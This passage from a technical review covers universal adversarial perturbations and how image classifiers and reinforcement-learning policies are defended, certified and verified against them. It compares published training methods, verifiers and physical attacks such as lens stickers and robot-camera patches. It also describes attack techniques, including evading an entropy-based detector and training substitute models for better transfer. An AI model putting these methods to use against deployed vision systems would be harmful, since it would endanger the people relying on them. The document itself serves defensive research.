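Mummadi and colleagues measure robustness by how large a perturbation must be to do a given amount of damage. For classifiers, they search for the smallest ℓ∞ budget at which a single perturbation makes the network misclassify 75% of images. A larger budget means a more robust network, although the search can miss a smaller perturbation that would work.

On CIFAR-10, their ordinarily trained network had a clean accuracy of 93.25% and needed a budget of 14.9. They then fine-tuned it with many combinations of budget and loss weights. These are the results for networks with similar clean accuracy:

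| Images sharing a perturbation in training | Budget needed, clean accuracy about 91.6% | Budget needed, clean accuracy about 89.9% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (per-input training) | 31.6 | 38.1 |
| 8 | 29.9 | 37.1 |
| 64 | 38.1 | 44.1 |

Groups of 64 did better than per-input training by about 6, but groups of 8 did no better. Individual numbers are noisy, partly because the test used only 512 images. For example, with one choice of loss weights, per-input training gave a robustness of 93 at a budget of 22 but 64 at a budget of 26. Still, groups of 64 did better in most settings that kept clean accuracy high. They also did better against perturbations from the original 2016 algorithm, which uses a different search.

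The advantage looks smaller on ImageNet. Mummadi and colleagues used photographs from 200 of its classes and an ordinarily trained network that had a clean accuracy of 77.6% and a robustness of 8.4. Training with groups of 32 images raised robustness to 14.9 with almost no loss of accuracy, and to 25.6 at an accuracy of 72.7%. Per-input training did nearly as well, reaching a robustness of 23.9 at 71.8% accuracy. At about 75% accuracy, robustness was similar for the two methods, at 19.7 with groups and 20.2 with per-input training. Most of the reported threefold improvement therefore seems to come from adversarial training in general, and less of it from sharing perturbations.

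Sharing helped most on the street scenes of the Cityscapes collection, where a targeted attack again had to produce a chosen false scene on 95% of the pixels. Mummadi and colleagues compared two hardened networks with about the same performance on clean images, both slightly worse than the original:

| Training | Budget for a targeted universal attack | Budget for a targeted per-input attack | Budget for an untargeted universal attack |
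|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 19.9 | about 3 | 8.5 |
| Per-input | 62.5 | 11 | 25 |
| Shared, groups of 5 | 111.7 | 5.9 | 47.8 |

A perturbation of size 111.7 dominates the picture, and a person can see parts of the false scene in it. The results come from only 16 test images, but the differences are large.

Sharing perturbations made the network less robust to per-input attacks than per-input training did (middle column). Mummadi and colleagues' explanation is that a perturbation shared by several images, like a universal one, can't erase the existing edges in all of them, so the network mostly learns to resist added structure.

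The ordinary ImageNet network gave almost all perturbed images the same wrong label, but after either kind of adversarial training, the networks' mistakes were spread over many labels. This suggests that explanations based on dominant labels may need separate testing on adversarially trained networks.

### A perturbation for each class

In *Universal Adversarial Training with Class-Wise Perturbations*, Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2021) found that a universal perturbation doesn't harm all classes equally. When they attacked an ordinary ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a single universal perturbation, accuracy fell for every class except "bird". When they computed a separate perturbation for each class, accuracy fell to around 10% or lower for all ten classes. They concluded that training against one perturbation leaves some classes under-protected.

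Class-wise universal adversarial training keeps one running perturbation per class and adds it to the training images of that class. A single backward pass then updates the network and all the perturbations. A real attacker couldn't use these perturbations, because choosing the right one requires knowing the image's true label, but the defender has the labels during training.

Training by class amounts to shared adversarial training with inputs grouped by label. The expected loss under the worst perturbation for each class also lies between the universal and per-input risks. In the eight-input example, this loss equals the per-input risk, because a shift of −10 flips three of the four "A" inputs and a shift of +10 flips three of the four "B" inputs. Deep networks are more complicated, but the example shows how much stronger an attack can be when it only has to work on one class.

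Shafahi and colleagues had not released their code, so Benz and colleagues wrote their own version of universal training for comparison. In each cell, the first number is clean accuracy and the second is accuracy under universal attack, with an ℓ∞ budget of 8:

| Training | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10, wide ResNet | CIFAR-100, wide ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9% / 20.9% | 96.2% / 20.2% | 81.9% / 5.4% |
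| Per-input PGD | 83.8% / 82.6% | 86.8% / 86.1% | 60.5% / 59.8% |
| Universal, one perturbation | 93.7% / 88.5% | 94.4% / 89.8% | 76.0% / 71.8% |
| Universal, one per class | 93.6% / 93.0% | 94.9% / 94.8% | 77.1% / 74.0% |

Benz and colleagues call the wide network with class-wise training "almost immune" to universal perturbations on CIFAR-10. The attack they used barely affects it, but a different search might find a more damaging perturbation. They also say that class-wise training improves clean accuracy, which holds for the wide networks but not for every ResNet-18.

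The loss of clean accuracy is clearer on harder images. On ten classes of full-size ImageNet photographs, class-wise training lowered a wide ResNet's clean accuracy from 97.6% to 91.0%. It raised accuracy under attack from 49.6% to 90.4%, compared with 81.3% for training with one perturbation.

*Defending Against Universal Attack via Curvature-Aware Category Adversarial Training* (Du, Zheng and colleagues, 2022) also gives each class its own perturbation. According to *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025), the method runs the minimisation and maximisation in parallel to save time, and the paper reports better accuracy under attack than earlier methods on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

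*The Enemy of My Enemy is My Friend* (2022) describes per-input adversarial training that uses class perturbations to lower the loss instead of raising it. It maintains one perturbation per class throughout training, updating it with one PGD step per batch. Adding the perturbation to an image moves the image towards the region where the network is most confident of the right class.

*The Power of Many* (2025) returns to computing the attack in advance. Its method stores a universal transformation instead of a set of finished perturbations, and uses it during training to produce a different perturbation for each image with little computation. This avoids the most obvious weakness of the 2016 pool, which is that the network trains on the same small set of patterns over and over.

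### Can one running perturbation keep up?

Mummadi and colleagues questioned whether a perturbation that changes a little with each batch can keep up with the network's changing weights. If it can't, the network trains against an outdated attack, and a new attack on the finished network should do much more damage.

The CIFAR-10 results with alternating updates are fairly reassuring on this point. Shafahi and colleagues computed new universal perturbations against their trained networks, and accuracy under attack was 1.7 points below clean accuracy with the sign rule and 2.7 points below with the Adam rule. The large steps probably help, since they can reverse the whole perturbation in two batches. Benz and colleagues found a wider gap, about five points, in their own version of the training. Their attack left the ordinary wide ResNet with 20.2% accuracy, compared with 9.2% in Shafahi and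 colleagues' test, so the wider gap does not simply reflect a stronger attack.

The AlexNet results are more worrying. Accuracy under attack fell from 42.0% to 28.3% when training switched to a single backward pass, even though this makes the perturbation's gradient only one update older. Each version has only one reported result, so it is hard to be sure that the delay is the cause. Training both versions several times and adding a longer delay would test this.

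The measured robustness also hasn't been proven to hold against better attacks. *Cross-Input Certified Training for Universal Perturbations* (2024) reports a certified accuracy of only 0.87% for universal training on CIFAR-10, although failing to certify a network doesn't show that an effective attack exists.

### Attacks computed for each image

A network that resists universal perturbations can still be very vulnerable to per-input ones. Shafahi and colleagues' universally trained CIFAR-10 network had 91.8% accuracy under universal attack but only 17.2% under 20-step PGD, compared with 45.8% for per-input PGD training at the same budget. Universal training with the Adam rule was almost as good against universal attacks, but its accuracy under PGD was just 2.6%.

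Shafahi and colleagues emphasise that 17.2% is more than FGSM training achieves at the same computational cost. Their FGSM-trained network classified 95.2% of images correctly under FGSM but none under PGD. *Fast is better than free* (2020) calls this failure "catastrophic overfitting", in which accuracy under PGD suddenly collapses during training. It reports that FGSM training can work with a suitable starting point and step size, and that stopping early can rescue some failed runs. FGSM training's 0.0% is therefore a poor baseline, and beating it doesn't make universal training a useful defence against per-input attacks.

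Universal training can also help an attacker who has no access to the target. Shafahi and colleagues computed per-input PGD perturbations on one CIFAR-10 network and used them against others. The other networks averaged 74.9% accuracy against perturbations computed on an ordinary network, but 35.4% against those computed on the universally trained network. An attacker could therefore universally train a substitute model to get perturbations that transfer better. The universally trained network kept 90.0% accuracy against perturbations from the ordinary network, but only 70.4% against those from a PGD-trained network.

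Whether the weakness to per-input attacks matters depends on the attacker. Universal training addresses an attacker who must choose one pattern before knowing what the camera will see, such as someone who can only put a sticker on it. It offers much less protection against an attacker who can read and alter each image before the network receives it.

### Later retests

Since 2018, it has become possible to use per-input adversarial training on ImageNet networks while keeping good clean accuracy. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* tests a hardened ConvNeXt-L, a large convolutional network with a clean accuracy of 78.0%. The paper's universal attack made the network predict the attacker's target class on 5.9% of images, while four other attacks succeeded on 0% to 2.6%. The attack used a public CLIP model instead of the network's gradients, so a white-box attacker would probably do better.

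The same paper lists the large amount of computation needed for training and lower clean accuracy as continuing problems with such defences. *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders* (2026) also notes the reduction in clean accuracy. It studies networks that many developers reuse as the first stage of their own models, so a single attack on the shared stage can affect every model built on it.

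In 2025, Sun and colleagues compared several fine-tuning methods as defenses against universal perturbations that make a network predict a chosen class. Their method, Democratic Training, is based on the observation that these perturbations lower the entropy of the network's deep layers. For each image, it searches for a small change that lowers the entropy in one deep layer, then trains the network to label the changed image correctly. It needs at most 5% of the training images and took between 7 and 36 minutes per network.

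The table gives averages over six networks. An attack succeeds if the network assigns the image to the target class.

| Fine-tuning | Attack success | Accuracy under attack | Change in clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | 12% | – |
| Ten stored universal perturbations | 22.3% | 47.6% | 0.0 points |
| Per-input PGD, untargeted | 45.5% | 29.5% | −16.8 points |
| Per-input PGD, aimed at the attacker's target | 16.7% | 46.4% | −10.4 points |
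| TRADES | 2.2% | 81.6% | −11.0 points |
| Democratic Training | 3% | 67% | −2 points |

TRADES is a per-input method that penalises the network for giving different outputs on the clean and perturbed versions of an image. It gave the highest accuracy under attack but lost 11 points of accuracy on clean images, while Democratic Training lost only about 2. The method using stored perturbations did better than the 2016 experiment would suggest, but Sun and colleagues gave both it and targeted PGD an unrealistic advantage by telling the defender the attacker's target class.

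The poor results for PGD may understate what longer adversarial training can do, because Sun and colleagues limited it to the same small set of images and number of search steps as their own method. This limit does make the comparison fair in terms of computation. The comparison also leaves out Shafahi and colleagues' universal training, shared adversarial training and class-wise training.

A more serious concern is that Sun and colleagues seem to have computed the perturbations for their main tests on the original networks, then reused them on the repaired networks. A perturbation computed against a repaired network might fool it more often.

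## Certified guarantees and other defences

Attacks can miss the worst perturbation, so they can't prove that a network is robust. To certify a network against universal perturbations, the defender has to prove a lower bound on this quantity, for a set of n inputs:

min over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of [ the network's accuracy on x₁ + δ, x₂ + δ, …, xₙ + δ ]

The true value lies between the certified bound and the network's accuracy under the strongest known attack.

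### Why a per-input certificate is enough but pessimistic

Most verifiers take one input at a time and try to prove that the network's output is correct under every perturbation within the budget. If they succeed on 60% of the inputs, no single perturbation applied to all the inputs can push accuracy below 60%. Zeng, Shi and colleagues (2023) note in *Towards Robustness Certification Against Universal Perturbations* that this bound is valid but over-conservative, because it also covers attackers who choose a different perturbation for each input.

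In the linear example with eight inputs, per-input certification guarantees only 2 correct answers, although every shared perturbation leaves at least 5 correct. No single shift can flip both 2 and −3, because the first needs a shift below −2 and the second a shift above 3. Similarly, no single shift can flip both 5 and −6, or both 8 and −9.

*Relational DNN Verification With Cross Executional Bound Refinement* (Banerjee and Singh, 2024) uses a pair like this to show what per-input verifiers can't do. Each input has a perturbation that fools the network, so both per-input proofs fail however good the verifier is, and the proof has to consider both inputs together.

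### Interval bound propagation

Exact verification is NP-hard even for one input, so no known algorithm does it efficiently for every network. According to *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026), verifiers either approximate or use much more computation.

Interval bound propagation is one of the simplest approximations. It replaces each pixel with the range of values that the attacker could give it, so a pixel of 0.50 with a budget of 0.03 becomes the interval from 0.47 to 0.53. Layer by layer, the program computes the lowest and highest output that the previous layer's intervals allow for each unit. If the lowest score for the true class is above the highest score for every other class, the network is certain to answer correctly.

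The intervals are often much too wide because the method ignores that different units depend on the same pixels. Suppose two hidden units both copy the pixel from the example above, and the output subtracts one from the other. The true output is always 0, but the computed interval runs from −0.06 to 0.06. This extra width builds up over the layers.

Certified training therefore puts the intervals into the loss, so that the network learns to keep them narrow. With l as the lowest possible score of the true class and uᵢ as the highest possible score of wrong class i, the loss is:

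ln( 1 + Σ over wrong classes of exp(uᵢ − l) )

This overestimates the worst loss within the budget, whereas adversarial training underestimates it because it relies on a search. The overestimate lowers clean accuracy, which was only 48.9% for a CIFAR-10 network trained this way with an ℓ∞ budget of 8 (on the 0 to 255 scale). SABR, a later per-input method, searches for a damaging perturbation and then propagates a smaller box around it instead of the whole budget, which raised clean accuracy to 52.4%.

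### CITRUS

*Cross-Input Certified Training for Universal Perturbations* adapts this idea to shared perturbations with a method called CITRUS. If a perturbation fools the network on one image and on at least one other image in the batch, it is among the perturbations that are harmful to the other images. Training an image on the other images' perturbations, and leaving out its own, is therefore enough to protect it against shared perturbations.

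For each batch of five images, CITRUS goes through these steps:

1. For each image xⱼ, run 20 steps of projected gradient descent to find a perturbation vⱼ that raises its loss. Keep vⱼ within ε − τ, where τ is the radius of the boxes in the next step.
2. Add vⱼ to every other image xᵢ and draw a box of radius τ around xᵢ + vⱼ. Each image gets four boxes.
3. Propagate each box through the network and compute the interval loss for the true label of xᵢ.
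4. Add up the losses and update the network.

When Xu and Singh put back an image's own perturbation, which their method leaves out, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 63.1% to 50.2%, while certified accuracy rose only from 39.9% to 40.1%.

The theory behind CITRUS concerns perturbations that fool the network on at least k inputs. If the worst universal perturbation is one of these, the universal risk is at most the expected loss when each input receives the worst of them. A larger k gives a tighter bound, but CITRUS uses k = 2 because that makes the algorithm efficient. The boxes surround only one perturbation per image and can miss others, so a low training loss doesn't guarantee anything. Xu and Singh get the certificate by running a separate verifier on the finished network.

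They verify the test images in sets of five and average the results. This lets the attacker choose a new perturbation for each set, so the average is a lower bound for the whole test set. The group risk in shared adversarial training is an upper bound on the universal risk for the same reason.

Each cell below shows clean accuracy first, then certified accuracy under a shared perturbation. The ℓ∞ budgets are on the 0 to 255 scale. TAPS is another per-input method that combines intervals with adversarial search. TinyImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet.

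| Training | CIFAR-10, budget 2 | CIFAR-10, budget 8 | TinyImageNet, budget 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals over the whole budget | 66.8% / 59.4% | 48.9% / 39.1% | 25.9% / 18.5% |
| SABR | 79.2% / 65.4% | 52.4% / 41.6% | 28.9% / 21.5% |
| TAPS | 79.8% / 66.6% | 52.8% / 40.9% | 29.0% / 24.7% |
| CITRUS | 83.5% / 67.0% | 63.1% / 39.9% | 35.6% / 26.3% |

CITRUS mainly improves clean accuracy. Its certified accuracy is the highest in two of these three columns, though by small margins, and SABR and TAPS both do slightly better at the larger CIFAR-10 budget. Larger boxes or batches would raise its certified accuracy but lower its clean accuracy. The running time also grows with the square of the batch size.

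The comparison with universal adversarial training is harder to interpret. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8, class-wise universal training has a clean accuracy of 94.9% but a certified accuracy of 1.5%, and per-input PGD training has a certified accuracy of 0.0%. Benz and colleagues' attack left a class-wise network with the same clean accuracy at 94.8%. If both figures describe the same network, its worst-case accuracy could be anywhere between 1.5% and 94.8%. For CITRUS, the range is 39.9% to 63.1%. The lower bound is a meaningful guarantee, but getting it reduces clean accuracy by more than 30 points, and even the upper bound is well below the accuracy that universal training keeps against the attacks tried so far.

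### Verifying several inputs at once

Zeng and colleagues built the first verifier for shared perturbations. For each input and each wrong class, an existing verifier computes a linear lower bound, a·δ + b, on the margin (the true class's score minus the wrong class's). An integer program then searches for the δ that leaves the fewest inputs with provably positive margins. In the eight-input example, the linear bounds are exact, so the program would return the correct answer, 5 of 8. A per-input verifier gets 2 of 8 because it minimises each bound separately.

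In this method, the number of integer variables depends only on the number of inputs and classes. An exact encoding of the whole network would need an integer variable for almost every unit and input, and would be far too slow to solve.

Zeng and colleagues also prove how far a certificate for n randomly drawn inputs extends to the whole data distribution. With probability 1 − ξ, the network's accuracy under any shared perturbation is at least the certified accuracy minus t, where t solves:

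(1 + 4t)·ln(1 + 4t) − 4t = (4/n)·ln(1/ξ)

At 95% confidence, t is about 13 percentage points for 100 inputs and 1.2 points for 10,000. Unlike an attacker's fooling rate, this bound doesn't need a second set of images, because the worst perturbation for the whole distribution doesn't depend on which inputs the defender drew, and the certificate covers it along with all the others.

The method still loses precision because it computes the linear functions for each input separately. Banerjee, Xu and Singh's *Input-Relational Verification of Deep Neural Networks* instead tracks how the network's internal values differ between inputs, but this takes a lot of computation when there are many inputs. Banerjee and Singh's verifier RACoon needs less. A ReLU unit with input x never outputs less than αx for any slope α between 0 and 1, so any such slope gives a valid lower bound. RACoon chooses the slopes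 for several inputs together to maximise the lower bound on a weighted average of their margins. If that bound is at least zero, no shared perturbation can make all the margins negative.

We can see why this works from the scores of 2 and −3. After a shift of s, their margins are 2 + s and 3 − s. Either can be negative, but their average is always 2.5. On the networks that Banerjee and Singh tested, RACoon certified up to 16.5 percentage points more accuracy than Zeng and colleagues' method on MNIST and up to 22 points more on CIFAR-10.

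The remaining error comes from replacing ReLU units with straight lines. Suresh, Banerjee and Singh, in *Relational Verification Leaps Forward with RABBit*, reduce it with branch and bound, which splits the problem by whether a unit's input is positive or negative, so that the unit is exactly linear in each case. Splitting every unit would create an exponential number of cases, so their verifier RABBit splits only the units that seem to matter most. When RABBit proves that no single perturbation can fool every input in a group, it also adds a constraint to the integer program requiring at least one of them to be classified correctly. The pairs in the eight-input example are groups of this kind.

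With a time limit of one minute per input, RABBit certified 0.6 to 4.8 points more accuracy than the best earlier verifier on nine MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks. On a CITRUS-trained network with a budget of 2, it certified 83.6% accuracy. These figures exclude images that the network already misclassifies and use sets of 50 images, so they aren't comparable with the CITRUS table.

In all nine cases, the best earlier verifier treated each input separately, also used branch and bound, and beat RACoon. So far, splitting units seems to have helped more than considering inputs together, which has a proven benefit of only a few points. Per-input certificates may be less pessimistic for these networks than for the eight-input example, or current verifiers may miss most of the benefit of considering inputs together.

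Suresh and colleagues acknowledge that deterministic verifiers, including theirs, don't scale to ImageNet networks. Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, still describe verification over several inputs as "much underexplored". They argue that RABBit may split on the wrong quantities, and their own method instead uses the sign of the difference between a unit's values for two inputs. They tested it on a different property, whether similar inputs always produce similar outputs, so its value for universal perturbations is unknown.

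### Democratic Training

For networks too large to certify, defenders have to rely on methods they can only test with attacks. One is Democratic Training, in which Sun and colleagues fine-tune an already trained network on images altered to lower the entropy in its deep layers, as universal perturbations do.

The defender makes the low-entropy images by lowering the entropy of the last pooling or dense layer, which requires neither a universal perturbation nor the attacker's target class. The fine-tuning minimises a weighted sum of two cross-entropy losses, one for the low-entropy image and one for the original, both with the true label. To keep the first loss low, the network has to use more of the image's features.

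Sun and colleagues did test the obvious weakness of their main results, that the perturbations predate the repair. For six networks, they computed new perturbations on the repaired version with the same attack settings. The table shows how often the attack produced its target class:

| Network and dataset | Before repair | After repair, old perturbations | After repair, new perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|
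| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 71.4% | 0.2% | 11.5% |
| VGG-19, ImageNet | 70.1% | 7.7% | 28.8% |
| GoogLeNet, ImageNet | 58.4% | 0.4% | 5.8% |
| MobileNet, sign-language letters | 99.7% | 0.4% | 17.4% |
| ShuffleNetV2, Caltech101 (objects) | 84.2% | 1.8% | 40.9% |
| ResNet-50, EuroSAT (satellite images) | 78.4% | 4.8% | 36.9% |

The new perturbations succeed 23.6% of the time on average, about nine times as often as the old ones. Sun and colleagues call this rate very low, which seems too generous for the last two networks. The repair still clearly makes the attack harder, and it lowers clean accuracy by only 1 to 4 points.

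They give the attacker's budget only for the ImageNet ResNet-50, as 10 on the 0 to 255 scale, and don't specify the norm. When they raised the budget to 15 without repeating the repair, perturbations succeeded 11.5% of the time, compared with 91.3% on the original network. The repair also lowered the average success rate of visible patches covering 2% of the image from 60.1% to 1.4%. Both results appear to use perturbations computed before the repair.

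The repair works less well against untargeted perturbations. It lowered their average fooling rate from 90.7% to 30.0%, but the rate for VGG-19 was still 55.9%. For that network, the entropies of clean images and of images with untargeted perturbations overlapped, so the signal the method depends on was weak.

### Rectifying networks and detectors

Some defences leave the classifier unchanged and process the image before classification. One is the perturbation rectifying network, a second network that tries to remove the perturbation. Chaubey and colleagues list it among the early defences against universal perturbations. An accompanying detector can decide whether an image needs this treatment.

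The standard objection to rectifiers is that a rectifier and a classifier together are just a larger network, so a white-box attacker can compute a universal perturbation against the combination. The attacker can also evade a detector by adding a detection penalty to the attack's loss.

An experiment by Sun and colleagues tests the second part of this objection, although they designed it for another purpose. They changed the attack on the ImageNet ResNet-50 to also keep the deep layer's entropy high. Clean images had an average entropy of 7.1. The ordinary perturbation lowered this to 5.62 and succeeded 76.4% of the time, while one version of the modified perturbation had an entropy of 7.07 and succeeded 75.9% of the time. A detector that relied only on low average entropy would therefore miss this version, which is nearly as effective.

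This also weakens the explanation behind Democratic Training, since a universal perturbation evidently doesn't need to lower the entropy to work. Yet the repaired network resisted the modified perturbations almost completely, so the repair may work partly as a general form of adversarial training. But these perturbations were apparently also computed on the original network, so the result doesn't show resistance to an attacker who knows the defence and has the repaired parameters.

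Sun and colleagues also compared four other defences, averaging the results over six networks. Selective feature regeneration, which inserts extra layers to repair vulnerable features, reduced the success rate of targeted perturbations to 1.1% and lowered clean accuracy by 2.2 points. But its training requires a set of universal perturbations, each of which took more than 40 minutes to compute. DensePure removes noise from each image several times with different random seeds and takes a majority vote. It reduced attack success to 1.0%, but it lowered clean accuracy by 12.1 points and slows down every prediction. The other two defences, which limit the size of internal features, left attack success above 55%.

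### What each approach costs and assures

The methods are easiest to compare on CIFAR-10. The first three rows use an ℓ∞ budget of 8.

| Approach | Clean accuracy | Computation | Evidence of robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal adversarial training (Adam rule) | 94.3% | Two backward passes per batch | 91.6% accuracy under attack, 0.9% certified |
| SABR | 52.4% | About 4 hours of training | 41.6% certified |
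| CITRUS | 63.1% | About 20 hours of training | 39.9% certified |
| Democratic Training | About 90% | 21 minutes of repair | Old targeted perturbations succeed 3.1% of the time |

Verifying a CITRUS network on the CIFAR-10 test set takes about 11 more hours. Universal adversarial training looks like the better choice for most uses, because few applications can accept a classifier that is wrong on more than a third of clean images. Democratic Training suits someone who has been given a trained network and has few training images.

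A certificate is worth its drawbacks mainly where a guaranteed minimum matters more than average performance. It holds only for the norm and budget used in the proof, so a CITRUS certificate for changes of up to 8 per pixel doesn't cover a patch or a change of 12. It also doesn't cover an attacker who can perturb each image separately, and Xu and Singh warn that it could create a false sense of security where such attacks are feasible.

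## What universality means for a policy

A policy receives many observations in every episode, so "one perturbation for many inputs" can mean several things. The harm a perturbation causes depends on more than how many actions it changes.

### A definition based on return

Let J(δ) be a policy's expected return when the attacker adds δ to every observation. The perturbation is universal for that policy on that task if the attacker fixes δ before the episode begins and δ satisfies two constraints:

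1. ‖δ‖ ≤ ε
2. J(δ) ≤ J(0) − c

Here c is the loss of return that the attacker wants, and it replaces the fooling rate in the definition for classifiers. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Learn Shared Adversarial Features Across MDPs* (Korkmaz, 2021) uses return because there are no labels for the right action, so a changed action need not be a worse one. The paper also requires that a random perturbation of the same size leave the return roughly unchanged. Without this condition, a policy that any noise can disrupt would seem to have a particular weakness to adversarial perturbations.

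### Five levels of universality

| Level | The attacker uses the same change for | A less restricted attacker could |
|---|---|---|
| Frame | Every frame in the stacked agent state | Change new and old frames differently |
| Time step | Every step of an episode | Compute a new change at each step |
| Episode | Every episode of a task | Compute a new change for each episode |
| Task | Different games or jobs | Compute a new change for each task |
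| Policy | Separately trained policies | Compute a new change for each policy |

A perturbation can be universal at one level without being universal at the levels above it in the table. *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Tekgul and Marchal, 2021) adapts the 2016 algorithm to Atari agents in two ways. UAP-O adds one pattern to every frame in the stack. UAP-S adds a separate pattern for each position in the stack, so the attacker has to write directly into the policy's input. Both stay the same in every episode. Tekgul and Marchal assume the attacker can't rewrite the agent's memory, so UAP-S seems to fit their assumption only if software outside the agent assembles the stack.

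The difference between UAP-S and UAP-O could matter a lot for policies that rely on motion. If a network's first layer used only the differences between successive frames, UAP-O's pattern would cancel out, because it is the same in every frame. UAP-S could still create false motion, because its pattern can differ between the frames in a state.

An earlier attack, OSFW, is universal only over the time steps within a single episode. It averages loss gradients over the first states of an episode and adds the resulting perturbation to every later state. The attacker has to repeat the computation in every episode and pause the game while it runs. Tekgul and Marchal's version, OSFW(U), needs only one computation for all episodes.

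To test the higher levels of universality, Korkmaz computed a perturbation from one random state of an Atari game and added it to every state of a different game, or to the inputs of a policy trained with a different algorithm. The perturbation often lowered the score considerably. Universality over policies is the same thing as transfer. In *One Patch, Many Policies*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) optimised a single patch on one robot policy and found that it also disrupted four others, including on families of tasks that they had not used to compute it.

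### A sticker on the camera lens

The clearest physical case of a universal perturbation is a sticker on a camera lens. Li, Schmidt and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial camera stickers*, printed small coloured dots on transparent film and fixed the film over a lens. Each dot appears in the picture as a faint, blurry spot. They describe its effect on a pixel as a blend:

new value = (1 − α) · old value + α · γ

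Here γ is the colour of the dot and α is its opacity at that pixel. A black dot (γ = 0) with α = 0.3 lowers a white pixel from 1 to 0.7, but a dark pixel only from 0.1 to 0.07. With a sticker, the attacker therefore fixes a function of the image rather than a single δ, and the definition of universality still works if this function replaces o + δ.

Optics limit the attacker much more than a norm bound does. Printing a smaller dot makes the spot in the image more transparent without making it smaller, so fine patterns are impossible. Li and colleagues photographed a scene with and without a dot to measure a real dot's effect, then searched only over dot positions and ten printable colours. They tested six-dot stickers on five 1,000-frame videos, each showing an object from many angles and distances. On average, a ResNet-50 gave the right label on 27% of frames and the attacker's chosen label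 on about 52%.

These stickers are universal in a narrow sense, because Li and colleagues computed each one for a single kind of object, such as keyboards. They also tested the stickers on a classifier, not a policy. A sticker on a robot's camera would affect every frame of every episode, in every task, until someone removed it. *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (2023) describes related attacks that use a coloured film in front of the lens or translucent stickers with raindrop-like patterns.

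A patch fixed in the scene does not stay constant in the image. Liu and colleagues' patch lies still on the table, but its position, size and shape in the image change as the robot's wrist camera moves, and objects sometimes hide part of it. *When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025) accounts for this by optimising one patch over many random placements.

### The state-adversarial decision process

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, introduced a standard model for attacks on what a policy sees. Their state-adversarial Markov decision process adds one element to the ordinary kind, a set B(s) of false observations that the attacker may show in state s. Each step works as follows:

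1. The attacker picks a false observation ν(s) from B(s).
2. The policy receives ν(s) and chooses action a with probability π(a | ν(s)).
3. The environment moves on from the true state s, with probability T(s′ | s, a), and pays the reward.

The attacker never changes the true state directly. Altering the pixels of a Pong screen, for example, doesn't move the ball, and it affects the game only if it makes the policy move the paddle differently.

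For a fixed policy, the lowest value that any attacker can force satisfies this equation:

V(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σₐ π(a | ŝ) · Σₛ′ T(s′ | s, a) · [ R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′) ]

Zhang and colleagues prove that repeatedly applying the right-hand side to an initial guess for V converges to the true worst-case values. The procedure is almost the same as the usual one for finding an optimal policy, except that the choice at each step is a false observation instead of an action.

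The best attack on a fixed policy is therefore itself a policy. Its input is the true state, its action is the false observation, and its reward is the agent's reward with the sign reversed. The agent becomes part of the attacker's environment. Russo and Proutiere had already derived a similar result in *Optimal Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2019).

An attacker can use ordinary reinforcement learning to find an attack without the agent's gradients. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) did this for simulated robots in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*. They put "optimal" in quotation marks when describing these attackers because a neural network trained by trial and error only approximates the best attack.

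A simple example uses no neural network. An agent on a grid has learned the best route to a target, and an attacker can misreport the agent's position as one of the four neighbouring cells. This is enough to make the agent walk into a trap repeatedly. Some of a policy's vulnerability therefore comes from the task and the policy itself, and a smoother network would not remove it.

In this model, a universal perturbation is an attacking policy that ignores its input. It sets ν(s) = s + δ in every state.

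### Constant, slowly changing and unrestricted attackers

Take one policy and one perturbation budget. As with universal and per-input risk, an attacker with more freedom can always copy one with less. For the best attacker of each kind, this gives:

loss with one δ for all episodes ≤ loss with one δ per episode ≤ loss with a new δ at each step

An attacker who picks δ at the start of an episode has to remember it, while Zhang and colleagues' attacker sees only the current state. The ordering still holds because memory gives no advantage in a Markov decision process, where some policy that uses only the current state is at least as good as any other. If the agent stacks frames and the attacker can alter only the newest one, the state must include the perturbations already in the stack.

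Liang, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Game-Theoretic Robust RL Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations*, studied attackers between these extremes. As well as the usual budget ‖δₜ‖ ≤ ε, they limit how fast the perturbation may change:

‖δₜ₊₁ − δₜ‖ ≤ ε̄

If ε̄ is zero, the perturbation stays constant for the episode. If ε̄ is 2ε or more, the limit has no effect, because two perturbations within the budget can't differ by more than 2ε. The damage the best attacker can do never decreases as ε̄ rises from 0 to 2ε. Liang and colleagues mostly used ε̄ = ε/5, reasoning that real disturbances such as wind rarely reverse from one moment to the next.

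Attacks in practice don't always follow this ordering. Liang and colleagues trained attackers against one hardened agent and found that those with a tight limit of ε̄ = 0.02 did more damage than those with looser limits. They suggest that the tight limit helps by giving the attacker fewer options to search. A limit very close to zero, however, weakened the attack.

*CIVA* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared several attacks on DreamerV3, an agent that keeps a running memory of what it has seen. On a simulated walking task, a constant perturbation lowered the score by 23%, while four earlier attacks that compute a new perturbation at each step lowered it by 2% to 19%. On Pong, the constant perturbation lowered the score by 14%, and the same four attacks lowered it by 10% to 67%. Each result is an average over five episodes.

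Korkmaz found a larger reversal in the game JamesBond. Impact here is the drop in score as a share of the largest possible drop. With one search method, perturbations computed separately for each state had an impact of 0.10, but a single perturbation computed from a random state had an impact of 0.61. The single perturbation kept pushing the agent towards the same action, which stopped it from jumping far enough to clear obstacles, while the separate ones pushed it towards different actions in different states. With another search method, neither kind had much effect.

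The ordering compares the best possible attackers, so these results don't contradict it. They show that the step-by-step attacks were far from the best, probably because most of them are designed to change the current action or lower its estimated value without accounting for later steps. A step-by-step attack that does less damage than a constant perturbation with the same budget is a poor estimate of the worst case, so a fair test of a policy should include both kinds of attack.

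### Why changed actions are a poor measure of harm

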